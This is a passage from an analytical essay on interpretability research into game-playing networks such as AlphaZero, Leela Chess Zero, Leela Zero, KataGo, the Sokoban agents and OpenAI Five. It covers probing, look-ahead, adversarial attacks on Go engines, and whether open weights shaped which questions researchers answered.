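and the input and output parts change to match, the new network makes exactly the same moves. A finding about channel 55 can therefore carry over only as a finding that some channel, or some group of channels, does the same job. This does happen: FAR.AI's four other Sokoban networks developed path channels and extension kernels similar to those in the first. But those networks shared an architecture, a training program and a set of levels, which is more than Leela shares with AlphaZero.

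### The direct test on Leela

Hammersborg and Strümke provide the most direct evidence, because they used Leela's T30 networks to repeat DeepMind's concept study. T30 is much closer to AlphaZero than Leela's transformers are, since it is convolutional and learned through self-play. Hammersborg and Strümke trained probes on every block and used more closely spaced checkpoints early in training, when the networks change rapidly.

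They give no measure of the similarity they report, so readers have to compare two sets of plots by eye.

Some of their labels may also differ from DeepMind's. Their list of concepts defines a mate threat as an available checkmate, but a caption describes it as a threat by the opponent, which is what McGrath and colleagues tested. Their material concept covers only whether one side has more pieces, whereas McGrath and colleagues plotted a numerical material score from Stockfish.

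A bigger problem is that the test was too easy. Most competent chess networks probably represent check and attacked queens, so finding these concepts in T30 is weak evidence that it resembles AlphaZero in particular. AlphaZero's more unusual results would make a better test. Probe scores for Stockfish's threats and material fell sharply in AlphaZero's later layers, and the largest errors in predicting Stockfish's total score came from positions where a queen could be captured. If T30 showed the same patterns, the match would be much less likely to be a coincidence.

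Many of the concepts that were unreadable in AlphaZero concerned pawns, while Hammersborg and Strümke found pawn concepts more strongly represented in T30's earlier layers. The results may be compatible, because the DeepMind study tested many more pawn concepts, but only a concept-by-concept comparison would show whether they are.

McGrath and colleagues published plots for a second AlphaZero run, which supply a natural standard for "similar". Let $S_1(c,d)$ and $S_2(c,d)$ be the probe scores for concept $c$ at layer $d$ in the final networks of the two AlphaZero runs, and let $S_L(c,d)$ be the score in the final T30 network. One could then calculate

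$$R = \frac{\sum_{c,d}\lvert S_L(c,d) - S_1(c,d)\rvert}{\sum_{c,d}\lvert S_2(c,d) - S_1(c,d)\rvert}.$$

A result near 1 would mean that T30 differs from AlphaZero about as much as AlphaZero differs from itself, while a result of 5 would mean that the similarity is only superficial. The answer would be rough because outsiders would have to read AlphaZero's scores off the plots. But using only final networks avoids the need to match Leela's checkpoints to AlphaZero's training steps.

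According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), Leela's networks originally reduced the last block's output to 128 numbers before mapping them to 1,858 possible moves. The developers came to regard this as a bug and adopted a structure closer to AlphaZero's. This bottleneck could easily change what the final blocks have to compute without affecting how the early blocks represent check. Anyone comparing Leela's late layers with AlphaZero's should first check which output structure the Leela network uses.

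### How much AlphaZero's own runs differ

No reproduction can be expected to match AlphaZero more closely than a second training run of AlphaZero would. Even separate runs can differ considerably, as McGrath and colleagues found when they compared four of them after the opening moves of the Ruy Lopez.

| Black's third move | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
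| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Bishop to c5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Knight to f6 or pawn to a6 | 94.7% | 94.8% | 93.5% | 93.5% |

The runs differ completely in which of the two main moves they prefer, but the moves' combined probability is nearly the same in every run. Many human experts consider the two moves equally good. All the runs apparently learned that the choice was between these two, then came to favor different ones. McGrath and colleagues report many other cases of unstable preferences.

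The training loop could produce such strong preferences from almost nothing. Suppose that two moves each have a policy probability of 0.5, but the search finds an average value 0.01 higher for move $a$ than for move $b$. With 800 simulations and $C = 1$, the search divides its visits so that the two scores roughly balance:

$$Q_a + P_a\frac{\sqrt{800}}{1+N_a} = Q_b + P_b\frac{\sqrt{800}}{1+N_b}.$$

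Move $a$ gets about 57% of the visits. If the policy learns to match this split exactly, move $a$ gets 64% in the next search and 70% in the one after. Real training is noisier and the values keep changing, but an accidental early difference could still grow into a 90% preference.

Other results were much more stable. The piece values settled near the conventional ones across three runs, and most concepts became readable at similar depths in the second run. Together with the shuffled-channel argument, these comparisons suggest which findings from a reproduction might also hold for AlphaZero.

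| Kind of finding | Example | Should it hold for AlphaZero? |
|---|---|---|
| Information is present | A probe can read whether a queen can be captured | Very likely, if any strong player needs the information |
| Order of learning | Material comes before king safety | Likely with the same training method, but not at the same step |
| Which moves are serious candidates | Two main replies in the Ruy Lopez | Likely at similar strength |
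| Choice between nearly equal moves | Knight to f6 over pawn to a6 | Little better than a guess |
| Location in the network | A concept becomes readable by the tenth layer | Roughly, with the same architecture |
| Exact circuit | One channel or attention weight does a particular job | Not literally, though a similar mechanism may exist |

### Look-ahead without attention

The finding that Leela's T82 network looks ahead is harder to extend to AlphaZero. T82 is a transformer that treats every square like a word in a language model. Jenner and colleagues used this design in their analysis, and Cruz also says it lets researchers analyse particular squares. AlphaZero has no attention heads, so it has no direct counterpart to the attention weight that carries information from the third move back to the first.

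The rest of the method would still work. AlphaZero's layers also hold a separate list of activations for each square, so researchers could patch one square at a time and train probes for future moves. The Sokoban agents store their plans on the relevant squares even though their networks are convolutional, so AlphaZero could plausibly do the same in chess. DeepMind's evidence of look-ahead in AlphaZero is much weaker, because it comes from probes and covers only immediate threats and exchanges.

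Running the test on T30 would narrow this gap. It could work as follows.

1. Train T30 briefly to play from the current position alone, as Jenner and colleagues did with T82.

2. Select puzzles that T30 solves and a much weaker Leela network doesn't. Include as many of T82's puzzles as possible, so that differences between the two networks don't come from different positions.

3. For each puzzle, find a small change to the board that spoils the solution. Then patch each of the 64 squares after each of the 20 blocks, which takes 1,280 patches.

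4. Check whether the square where the third move lands matters much more than unrelated squares, as it did in T82's middle layers.

5. Train a probe to predict the third move, and compare it with probes on an untrained T30 and on the weaker network.

Information would have to travel differently in T30, because each block contains two convolutions and can carry information at most two squares. In the knight-sacrifice puzzle, one block is enough to get from h4, where the rook will land, to g6, where the knight lands. Crossing the board takes at least four blocks. For squares further apart, researchers could replace the attention-head experiments by patching the squares in between and watching when the information passes through them. They should also patch small groups of squares, because convolutions may spread information about a future move over the surrounding squares and make each one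 look unimportant.

Finding look-ahead in T30 would show that it doesn't require attention and can develop through self-play in a network very similar to AlphaZero's. That would be a good reason to expect it in AlphaZero too, although one T30 run can't show how often it develops. Not finding it would be harder to interpret, because T30 might look ahead and store the result in a form that these methods miss.

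It's unclear whether anyone has run this test. The published follow-ups to the T82 study are all on transformers. The unfinished blog post *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* has no results for other Leela networks. It recommends comparing what Leela networks learn at different sizes and stages of training, and that comparison could include T30.

### Ladders in Go

In Go, the open network is a closer match to the closed one. Leela Zero has the same design as AlphaGo Zero except for one extra input grid. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* examines how Leela Zero's strongest network, which has 40 blocks and 47 million weights, evaluates ladders.

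In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it (its liberties). In a ladder, the attacker chases a group diagonally across the board, and each attacking move leaves it one move from capture. The group is captured at the edge unless another of the defender's stones is in the way. A single distant stone can therefore decide whether a move is excellent or terrible. xela notes in *How LZ reads out ladders* that a ladder can take about 60 moves to read to the end, so it matters whether the policy can predict the outcome without reading through them.

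The researchers used activation patching to trace how Leela Zero detects a stone that breaks a ladder. They found that a very small part of the network is responsible for this detection and that one channel matters far more than the rest. The signal appears almost as early as it could, given how slowly convolutions spread information across the board. For example, a stone 12 diagonal steps away can't affect a square's activations until about the sixth block.

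That limit must also hold for AlphaGo Zero, because it follows from the shared architecture. It is less certain that a single channel dominates there, since another training run could have divided the work among several. AlphaGo Zero's games suggest that it could handle ladders, but *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* notes that earlier studies looked at the moves such programs play rather than the computations behind them. Outsiders know that AlphaGo Zero must have solved the problem somehow, and they have one example of how a nearly identical network solves it.

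KataGo is stronger than Leela Zero but would be a poor substitute for it on this question. KataGo's input already includes information about ladders, so its network has much less need to work them out.

Leela Zero's own networks may also differ from one another on unusual inputs. White receives extra points, called komi, for moving second, and two input grids indicate whether the player to move gives or receives them. Training uses only zeros and ones in these grids, but people have tried fractions to represent a smaller komi. The commenter who appears to be Wu recalls, with some doubt, that smaller networks gave fairly sensible answers while some later and larger ones gave nonsense. If he is right, two networks from the same project can behave similarly on normal positions but quite differently outside their training conditions. A study that relies on artificial inputs could easily find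 something true of only one of them.

### One weakness in many Go engines

Attacks on Go engines provide the best evidence that some findings carry over, including to closed systems. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo. Their program could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It loses to amateurs, yet it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

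The program gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually predicts a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it.

The researchers then played the same program, without further training, against two other open engines. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but a program that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against engines this strong. The rates probably understate how much of the weakness the engines share, because the program used KataGo's network to predict each opponent's replies, and those predictions were often wrong.

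Human players, who can adapt, did much better. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from the program's games and won 14 of 15 against a strong KataGo-based bot. He also beat Leela Zero when it searched 100,000 positions per move. Other people have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. FineArt is proprietary, so people could exploit a weakness discovered in an open network against a closed one without needing its weights.

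The likely explanation involves eyes, which are empty points enclosed by a group. A group with two eyes is safe from capture. A convolutional network has to pass information about eyes from stone to stone. The commenter on the Leela Zero post suggests that in a ring, this information may travel all the way around, making the network count the same eye again and wrongly treat the group as safe. He reports the same misjudgement in all four independently trained engines he tested. If his explanation is correct, AlphaGo Zero and the Go version of AlphaZero probably have this weakness too, since they use the same kind of network and also learned from self-play, where such rings are presumably rare.

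The details are less likely to carry over. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on positions that differed by a single stone, which determined whether a ring was complete. A few channels in layer 26 responded very differently, but earlier layers didn't. Nothing suggests that layer 26 plays this role in Leela Zero. An attack may not transfer between checkpoints of the same network. An attack that beat the latest KataGo also worked well on a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on a much earlier one.

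### Attacks on DeepMind's retrained AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind trained a program to exploit AlphaZero, but they used a retrained version, which they state is not the one from the original paper. In Go, the retrained version's policy alone won every game against two older programs, Pachi and GNU Go. The exploiting program still learned to beat it reliably, however many simulations AlphaZero ran.

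The exploit depends on how computers score Go. Human players remove hopeless stones before they count territory, but most Go software counts those stones unless the opponent has captured them. The attacker filled most of the board, both sides passed, and AlphaZero lost a game its value output had confidently predicted it would win.

Wang and colleagues independently found a similar weakness in KataGo. Without search, KataGo passed too early and lost 247 of 250 games to a program trained to provoke this. After its last ordinary move, it estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%. Both teams suggest that the networks had rarely seen such positions in self-play. The finding about the open engine closely matches the one about DeepMind's network, plausibly because the two share a training method. The same attack in chess beat only an early checkpoint of DeepMind's retrained AlphaZero,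 so the weakness doesn't extend to every game that networks can learn this way.

In a later version of their study, the DeepMind team attacked another AlphaZero replica at Go. Wang and colleagues report that the attacker won 90% of games against the network alone and 65% when the replica used 800 simulations per move. The DeepMind team told Wang and colleagues that it had used the original code and had checked with two of AlphaZero's developers that the reproduction was exact. This is probably the closest any published attack has come to the original. But because the replica is proprietary, Wang and colleagues could only estimate its strength by linking a series of old results. Their estimates range from the level of a top-300 player to slightly better than any human.

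### Which engines Lan and colleagues attacked

Schut and colleagues cite *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) as a finding about AlphaZero. Lan, Zhang and colleagues attacked four open-source Go programs: KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI. They didn't run any DeepMind network, and their only material from AlphaGo Zero was game records, including 19 self-play games that supplied starting positions.

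The attack adds one or two pointless stones to a position, usually inside territory that one player already controls. A strong KataGo with 800 simulations checks that the stones leave each side's chances nearly unchanged. The attack succeeds if the target badly misjudges who is winning or chooses a losing move. The table gives the share of games in which Lan and colleagues found a successful attack on each network when it was run without search, counting only errors of at least 70 percentage points in the chance of winning.

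| Network | Wrong evaluation | Wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 94% | 82% |
| Leela Zero | 84% | 93% |
| ELF OpenGo | 87% | 88% |
| CGI | 100% | 89% |

All four networks are highly vulnerable, so AlphaGo Zero's network is likely to be vulnerable too. But their ranking differs between the two columns. KataGo is by far the strongest player and resists wrong moves best, yet Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo both resist wrong evaluations better. Playing strength therefore does not reliably predict how vulnerable AlphaGo Zero would be.

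Search makes the attack harder. When KataGo ran 50 simulations on the AlphaGo Zero games, the attack produced wrong evaluations in 58% of them and wrong moves in 68%, with a lower threshold of 50 percentage points. (The abstract gives 58% for losing moves, but the detailed results give it for evaluations.) AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move even in training, and far more in its matches. Amateur players recognised 70% of the mistakes that engines made with search and all of those made by the networks alone.

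Lan and colleagues found that the networks often rely too heavily on the latest move. When they averaged KataGo's policy over two orderings of the recent moves, the one-stone attack's success at provoking wrong moves fell from 84% to 58%. AlphaGo Zero also receives recent positions as input, so it could well rely too heavily on the latest move too. Wang and colleagues object that the altered history is unrealistic because it implies that the engine has just played a pointless stone. A normal game might never reach such a position.

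The paper gives good reason to predict that AlphaZero makes this kind of mistake at Go when it searches little or not at all. But it tests neither AlphaZero nor chess, the game that Schut and colleagues studied.

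## Whether weight availability decided which questions were answered

Lan and colleagues could run their attacks on four open Go programs but not on AlphaZero, and most outsiders who study game-playing agents have worked within the same limit. This suggests a broader claim, that the availability of weights did more than scientific priority to decide which questions about these agents got answers. The argument for it has three premises:

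1. Outsiders can experiment on a network's internals only if they hold its weights or can afford to train a similar network.
2. The agents most likely to make long plans, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, stayed closed.
3. The questions that researchers answered follow what was open, not what they ranked highest.

Anyone can check which networks were available by looking at what the developers released. It is harder to establish what researchers wanted to know before they considered which network they could use. The best evidence is research agendas and researchers' own accounts of why they chose a project, but agendas tend to suggest projects that readers can carry out, and researchers usually explain their choices after seeing the results.

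Even if all three premises are true, weight availability may not be the cause. Small networks take little compute to train and are easy to share and study, so open systems could attract more research for reasons other than their openness.

### What researchers said they wanted to know

*200 COP in MI: Interpreting Reinforcement Learning*, a list of open problems by Neel Nanda, begins with general questions about whether agents represent goals internally, form plans, or ever simulate other agents, especially when several act together. Nanda, who mainly studies the internals of language models, calls his views on reinforcement learning "fairly uninformed takes" and says he had seen little work on the subject.

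Nanda then suggests specific projects, including repeating part of the AlphaZero study on Leela Chess Zero, trying the same methods on an open Go program, interpreting an agent that shows goal misgeneralization, and training a small version of Guez and colleagues' agent to look for planning. Researchers have since done something close to each of the four. This could mean that priorities decided what they studied, but he had already chosen projects that outsiders could do.

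His practical advice also steers newcomers away from the large closed agents. He recommends the smallest network that works, simple sets of states and actions, and tasks where the current state is enough to choose an action without any history. OpenAI Five is large, complicated and dependent on its memory, so a newcomer following this advice would have avoided it even if OpenAI had released the weights.

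The general questions are better evidence of what researchers prioritized, because they don't name a system. Researchers have answered the question about plans well for Sokoban agents and partly answered the question about goals for maze agents. They have barely studied the question about simulating other agents, and none of Nanda's suggested projects involves teammates or hidden information. The questions researchers prioritized are therefore much the same as the ones they could study with available weights, so it is difficult to tell whether priority or availability mattered more.

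In *38.3*, a podcast interview with Filan (2024), Erik Jenner, who led the study of look-ahead in Leela, said that worry about catastrophic risks from AI partly motivated the project, because people who work on those risks fear systems that search or plan internally. His team would have liked to find a clear search tree but settled for showing that the network represents its likely future moves and uses them. Jenner said they chose this definition mainly because they could demonstrate it, not because they had worked out which kinds of planning are dangerous. They had the weights throughout, so they shifted from search to look-ahead because of the difficulty of the experiment.

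### Questions, access and answers

| Question | System | Who studied it | Access | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a self-taught chess network contain human concepts? | AlphaZero | McGrath and colleagues | Privileged | Good for presence, weak for use |
| Does it contain ideas that are new to humans? | AlphaZero | Schut and colleagues | Privileged | Suggestive |
| Does a chess network use future moves? | Leela | Jenner and colleagues, Cruz | Open weights | Good for tactical puzzles |
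| Does it compare lines of play before choosing? | Leela | Cruz, Lin and colleagues | Open weights | Weak |
| Does an agent make a plan and follow it? | Sokoban agents | Bush and colleagues, Taufeeque and colleagues | Retrained | Strong |
| Where does a learned model of a game go wrong? | Small MuZero agents | He and colleagues, Guei and colleagues | Retrained | Good for small agents |
| Which goal does an agent follow when two come apart? | Maze and CoinRun agents | Langosco and colleagues, Mini and colleagues | Trained for the question | Good for behaviour, partial for internals |
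| Does an agent plan minutes ahead with hidden information? | OpenAI Five | Raiman and colleagues | Privileged | Weak |
| Does an agent represent what teammates and opponents intend? | OpenAI Five | Raiman and colleagues, in part | Privileged | Very weak |
| Does an agent in a team game pursue victory or a stand-in such as gold? | OpenAI Five, AlphaStar | No known study | Closed to outsiders | None |

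The strongest evidence comes from networks whose weights outsiders had. Researchers changed the activations in Leela, the Sokoban agents and the maze agents, and saw the behaviour change. Among the studies that relied on privileged access, only Schut and colleagues did this, and only for themes that humans had labelled. Open weights may have helped by letting one team build on another's work. But most of the open studies are more recent, so better methods could explain part of the difference.

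The Sokoban plans extend about 50 steps, and the agent sees the whole board. The attacks that Raiman and colleagues predicted were up to 675 steps away. Success in Sokoban is therefore weak evidence of how a network would maintain a plan for ten times as many steps while guessing what the enemy is doing.

Even with access to the weights, an agent's goals would be harder to identify in a team game. If a hero stops collecting gold after a researcher edits its activations, the edit may have made it value gold less or expect a teammate to collect the gold. To tell which, the researcher would have to change the hero's expectations of its teammates separately from its goals, and nobody has shown how to do that in any game of this kind.

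### Insiders who had the weights

The AlphaZero study came close to addressing the look-ahead question in 2022. McGrath and colleagues explained a probe's largest errors by arguing that the network "has to encode some minimal form of look ahead".

This is an inference from the probe's errors and from how the engine searches. The team could have tested it by patching. A lack of computing power probably didn't stop them, since the later experiments on Leela took about a day on one graphics processor. They never say they decided against looking for search inside the network.

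They do give a reason for avoiding concept-based causal methods. Such methods require a diagram of what causes what, and a wrong diagram could misrepresent how the network works. This is a fair concern, but patching one square at a time needs no such diagram. They end the paper by asking whether people can "go beyond finding human knowledge and learn something new", which suggests that their interests lay elsewhere. Schut and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, took up that question next. The DeepMind researchers already had access to the weights and seem to have followed their own priorities.

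Guez and colleagues had the weights of the original Sokoban agent, and planning was the subject of their paper, but they chose to judge planning from behaviour alone. At OpenAI, Raiman and colleagues had the weights, the checkpoints and decoders that predicted attacks, but they didn't publish a test of whether altering the memory redirected an attack.

These cases show that holding the weights isn't enough. A defender of the claim could answer that privileged access limits the number of people who might think of a question or care about it. If each person with access has a probability $q$ of pursuing a given question, the chance that at least one of $n$ people does so is

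$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

With $q = 0.02$, the chance that at least one person pursues the question is about 18% for ten insiders and about 98% for 200 people with open weights. These numbers are illustrative and assume that people choose independently. Even so, with open weights, someone else would probably have pursued a question that insiders passed over for no particular reason.

### Open weights that few people studied

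This argument depends on people wanting to study a system once its weights are public, which is not always the case. Outsiders can download StarCraft II agents such as DI-star, but there is no known study of plans or goals inside them.

StarCraft II is the closest comparison for what might have happened if OpenAI had released OpenAI Five's weights, and it counts against the claim that weight availability decided which questions were answered. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI Five was much better known among alignment researchers, and its developers had already published evidence that might indicate planning. Releasing its weights would have given outsiders an obvious next experiment, which the StarCraft agents don't offer.

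Leela's history also casts doubt on whether weight availability was decisive. Its weights have been public since 2018, but the first study to find look-ahead by changing its activations appeared in 2024. Open weights made that study possible but did not determine when it happened. Others then built on it quickly. Jenner told Filan in 2024 that independent researchers who came across the paper had already run small experiments on the same network. A critic responded with *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, which describes the question as a long-standing research interest. Access seems to have mattered more for checking and extending the result than for prompting the question.

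### Agents trained because the question came first

Sometimes researchers chose a question and then trained the network they needed. Langosco and colleagues did this for Hubinger's maze experiment. No developer had released a suitable network, but this was hardly an obstacle because each agent took little more than a day to train. Mini and colleagues later reused one of these maze networks. They say they chose it because it shows goal misgeneralization, is large enough to be challenging to understand, and plays in a setting where people can easily interpret its behaviour.

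The best testimony for the claim comes from work on Sokoban. In *Pacing Outside the Box: RNNs Learn to Plan in Sokoban*, the FAR.AI researchers announced their retrained agent and explained why they had released it. They wrote that people had plenty of ideas for finding and interpreting search in a network but had done very little of this work, "partly because we did not have a clear-cut example" to study. One commenter called it "a real shame" that the original agent was closed source.

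This is direct evidence that the lack of a suitable open network delayed work on a question people already cared about. FAR.AI had an interest in making its release seem important, but it claimed only that the missing network was part of the reason for the delay. Another part appears in a reply to the commenter, evidently from one of the researchers, who regretted having learned of the original agent only about a year earlier. DeepMind had published its paper in 2019, so for several years these researchers wouldn't have known to use the agent's weights even if DeepMind had released them.

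Retraining also took skill. Taufeeque and colleagues write that reproducing DeepMind's results "proved challenging", and that they could spend more time on it because they weren't also inventing a new training method. The other team, whose earlier copy had learned more slowly, wanted it only as a baseline for its own algorithm. Two members of that team, Stephen Chung and David Krueger, later joined Bush and colleagues to look for plans in a Sokoban agent. Their experience training such an agent probably made the new project easier to start.

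The Cambridge and FAR.AI projects ran at about the same time, and each trained its own agent. FAR.AI's release therefore didn't cause the Cambridge study, although the two projects shared a researcher. Interest in the question, adequate experience with training and a modest computing bill were enough for both.

### A closed system without a substitute

OpenAI Five lacks any known open reproduction of similar strength. Retraining it is the only other way for outsiders to experiment on its internals, and Rerun gives a rough idea of the cost. It used 1,024 graphics processors for two months:

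$$1{,}024 \times 61 \times 24 \approx 1.5 \text{ million GPU-hours}.$$

At a hypothetical dollar per hour, that comes to $1.5 million. The 51,200 ordinary processors that ran the game would add about 75 million processor-hours, or $750,000 at one cent each. Outsiders would also have to write the training system and find the right settings.

Using released weights would cost far less. The 159 million weights take up about 640 megabytes at four bytes each, and the network acts only 7.5 times a second for each hero. A laboratory could run it on ordinary equipment, though it would need a matching version of Dota 2 and OpenAI's scripts. Keeping the weights closed therefore turned an affordable experiment into one that costs millions, which makes this the strongest case for the claim that availability was decisive.

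### Other explanations

Outsiders often can't run experiments on a network's internals because its weights are closed and it is too expensive to reproduce. If they could have downloaded OpenAI Five, its training cost wouldn't have kept them from studying it. They were able to study Sokoban agents despite closed weights because retraining was cheap. The first premise already accounts for training cost because it includes networks that outsiders can afford to train.

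The supply of ready-made labels is a cause that depends less on weight availability. McGrath and colleagues note that in chess "we do not need to start from scratch", because engines already contain short functions for concepts such as king safety. Lichess supplied the puzzles for the look-ahead studies. But a shortage of ready-made labels doesn't explain the lack of work on plans in Dota 2 or StarCraft II, because Raiman and colleagues got their labels from what happened later in each game, and anyone running an open StarCraft agent could do the same.

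The shortage of suitable positions did affect the question of learned search. Jenner described to Filan an unpublished experiment on positions where either of two first moves leads to checkmate. When his team interfered with one of the moves, the network's value output stayed high. When they interfered with both, the network no longer evaluated the position as a win, and the drop was larger than the two separate effects combined. This is what one would expect if the value output behaves roughly like

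$$v = \max(v_A, v_B, v_{\text{other}}),$$

where $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the values of the two mating lines. Suppose that both are 0.9 and the best alternative is worth 0.1. Removing one line leaves 0.9, but removing both leaves 0.1.

The result doesn't show that the network compares the lines. The value output can't go higher than its value for a guaranteed win, so if each line separately adds enough evidence to push the output near that limit, removing one will also make little difference. The team had the weights but lacked a good set of positions. They tried only a few, because they had no easy way to find many with this property automatically.

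Tools and architecture probably influenced when the work on Leela happened. The method that Jenner and colleagues used suits Leela's transformers, and their study appeared within about two years of the first of those transformers. Nanda recommends software that works immediately on GPT-style language models but takes some effort to adapt to other designs. Adapting it to AlphaZero's convolutions or OpenAI Five's LSTM would have taken more effort. However, the strongest results came from the Sokoban agents, which combine convolutions with an LSTM.

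It also helps to know what kind of computation to look for. The critic's post quotes the look-ahead paper as choosing chess because people can design chess engines by hand, so "we know what reasoning to look for in chess-playing networks". The same is true of Sokoban and mazes, for which programmers have long written solvers. What a good Dota 2 team should compute is much less clear, so even with the weights, an experimenter might struggle to form a precise hypothesis.

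Game licences are a weaker explanation. Blizzard owns StarCraft II and Valve owns Dota 2, while nobody owns chess or Go. But SenseTime and Tencent announced releases of trained StarCraft II agents, so a company's ownership of a game doesn't by itself prevent others from sharing weights. Valve's terms might have made OpenAI Five harder to release, but OpenAI hasn't given this as its reason.

Many interpretability researchers now work on language models, which leaves fewer to study games. Jenner told Filan that his chess findings were "unusually clean" and that planning in a language model might look quite different. He thought similar work on language models would be much harder but probably closer to what matters. Neither he nor his co-authors had concrete plans to continue with chess. The focus on language models could explain why open StarCraft agents received no attention, but it doesn't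 explain why the researchers who still studied games chose Leela and Sokoban.

### How well the premises hold up

Outsiders need a network's weights, or the means to train a similar network, to run experiments that alter activations, unless a hosted model allows them. Neither DeepMind nor OpenAI offered such a model for these agents. Outsiders can answer some other questions about a closed system just by playing against it. For example, Go players beat the proprietary FineArt by using a weakness first found in KataGo.

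The original agents with the longest horizons stayed closed. This matters a great deal for OpenAI Five, because outsiders have no substitute. It matters less for AlphaStar, because researchers could have started with DI-star but haven't.

The weakest premise is that researchers answered questions according to which models were open instead of which questions had priority. Plans and goals were high on Nanda's list, and researchers made considerable progress on both, sometimes training a network when no suitable one existed. Availability affected how they studied each question more than which questions they answered. They studied plans in a puzzle where the agent sees everything and acts alone, and goals in mazes that a small network can solve. These settings left out teammates, opponents and hidden information, which are part of what made planning and goals in OpenAI Five interesting.

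Critics of the claim are therefore right that researchers didn't simply study whatever they could download, but as its defenders argue, closed weights did prevent nearly everyone from attempting the hardest versions of these questions. The evidence for a general rule is thin because it comes from a few agents and a small group of researchers, some of whom worked on several of the studies.

### Evidence that could separate the causes

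A release of weights creates a natural experiment. Let $A_0$ and $A_1$ be the number of studies of a system's internals in the two years before and after its release, and let $B_0$ and $B_1$ be the numbers for a similar system that stayed closed. The effect of the release is roughly

$$(A_1 - A_0) - (B_1 - B_0).$$

Subtracting the change in the closed system removes trends that affect both systems, such as the move to language models. The counts would be very small, and developers may release exactly the systems people already want to study. The comparison would also have to exclude studies that didn't use the released weights, such as the Cambridge work on Sokoban.

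A more direct test would be to publish a tool for recording and altering DI-star's activations, along with a set of labelled games, without changing its weights. If studies of its plans soon followed, the lack of tools and labels had been the obstacle; if none did, a lack of interest would be more likely. Releasing OpenAI Five's weights without any new tools would test whether the missing weights were the obstacle.

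The look-ahead test could also show how much architecture affects the time such research takes, if equally experienced teams ran it on Leela's convolutional T30 and its transformer T82 with the same puzzles. If the T30 team needed much longer, architecture would explain part of the delay between Leela's first release and the 2024 study.

Determining whether research priorities decided which questions were answered requires a different kind of evidence. A survey could ask researchers to rank questions before telling them which systems are available, then ask which projects they abandoned and why. DeepMind and OpenAI could disclose which projects their own staff proposed and which were turned down. If staff proposed causal tests of planning but managers assigned them to other work, priorities decided the matter inside the companies. If nobody proposed such tests, giving more people access might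 have led someone to run them.
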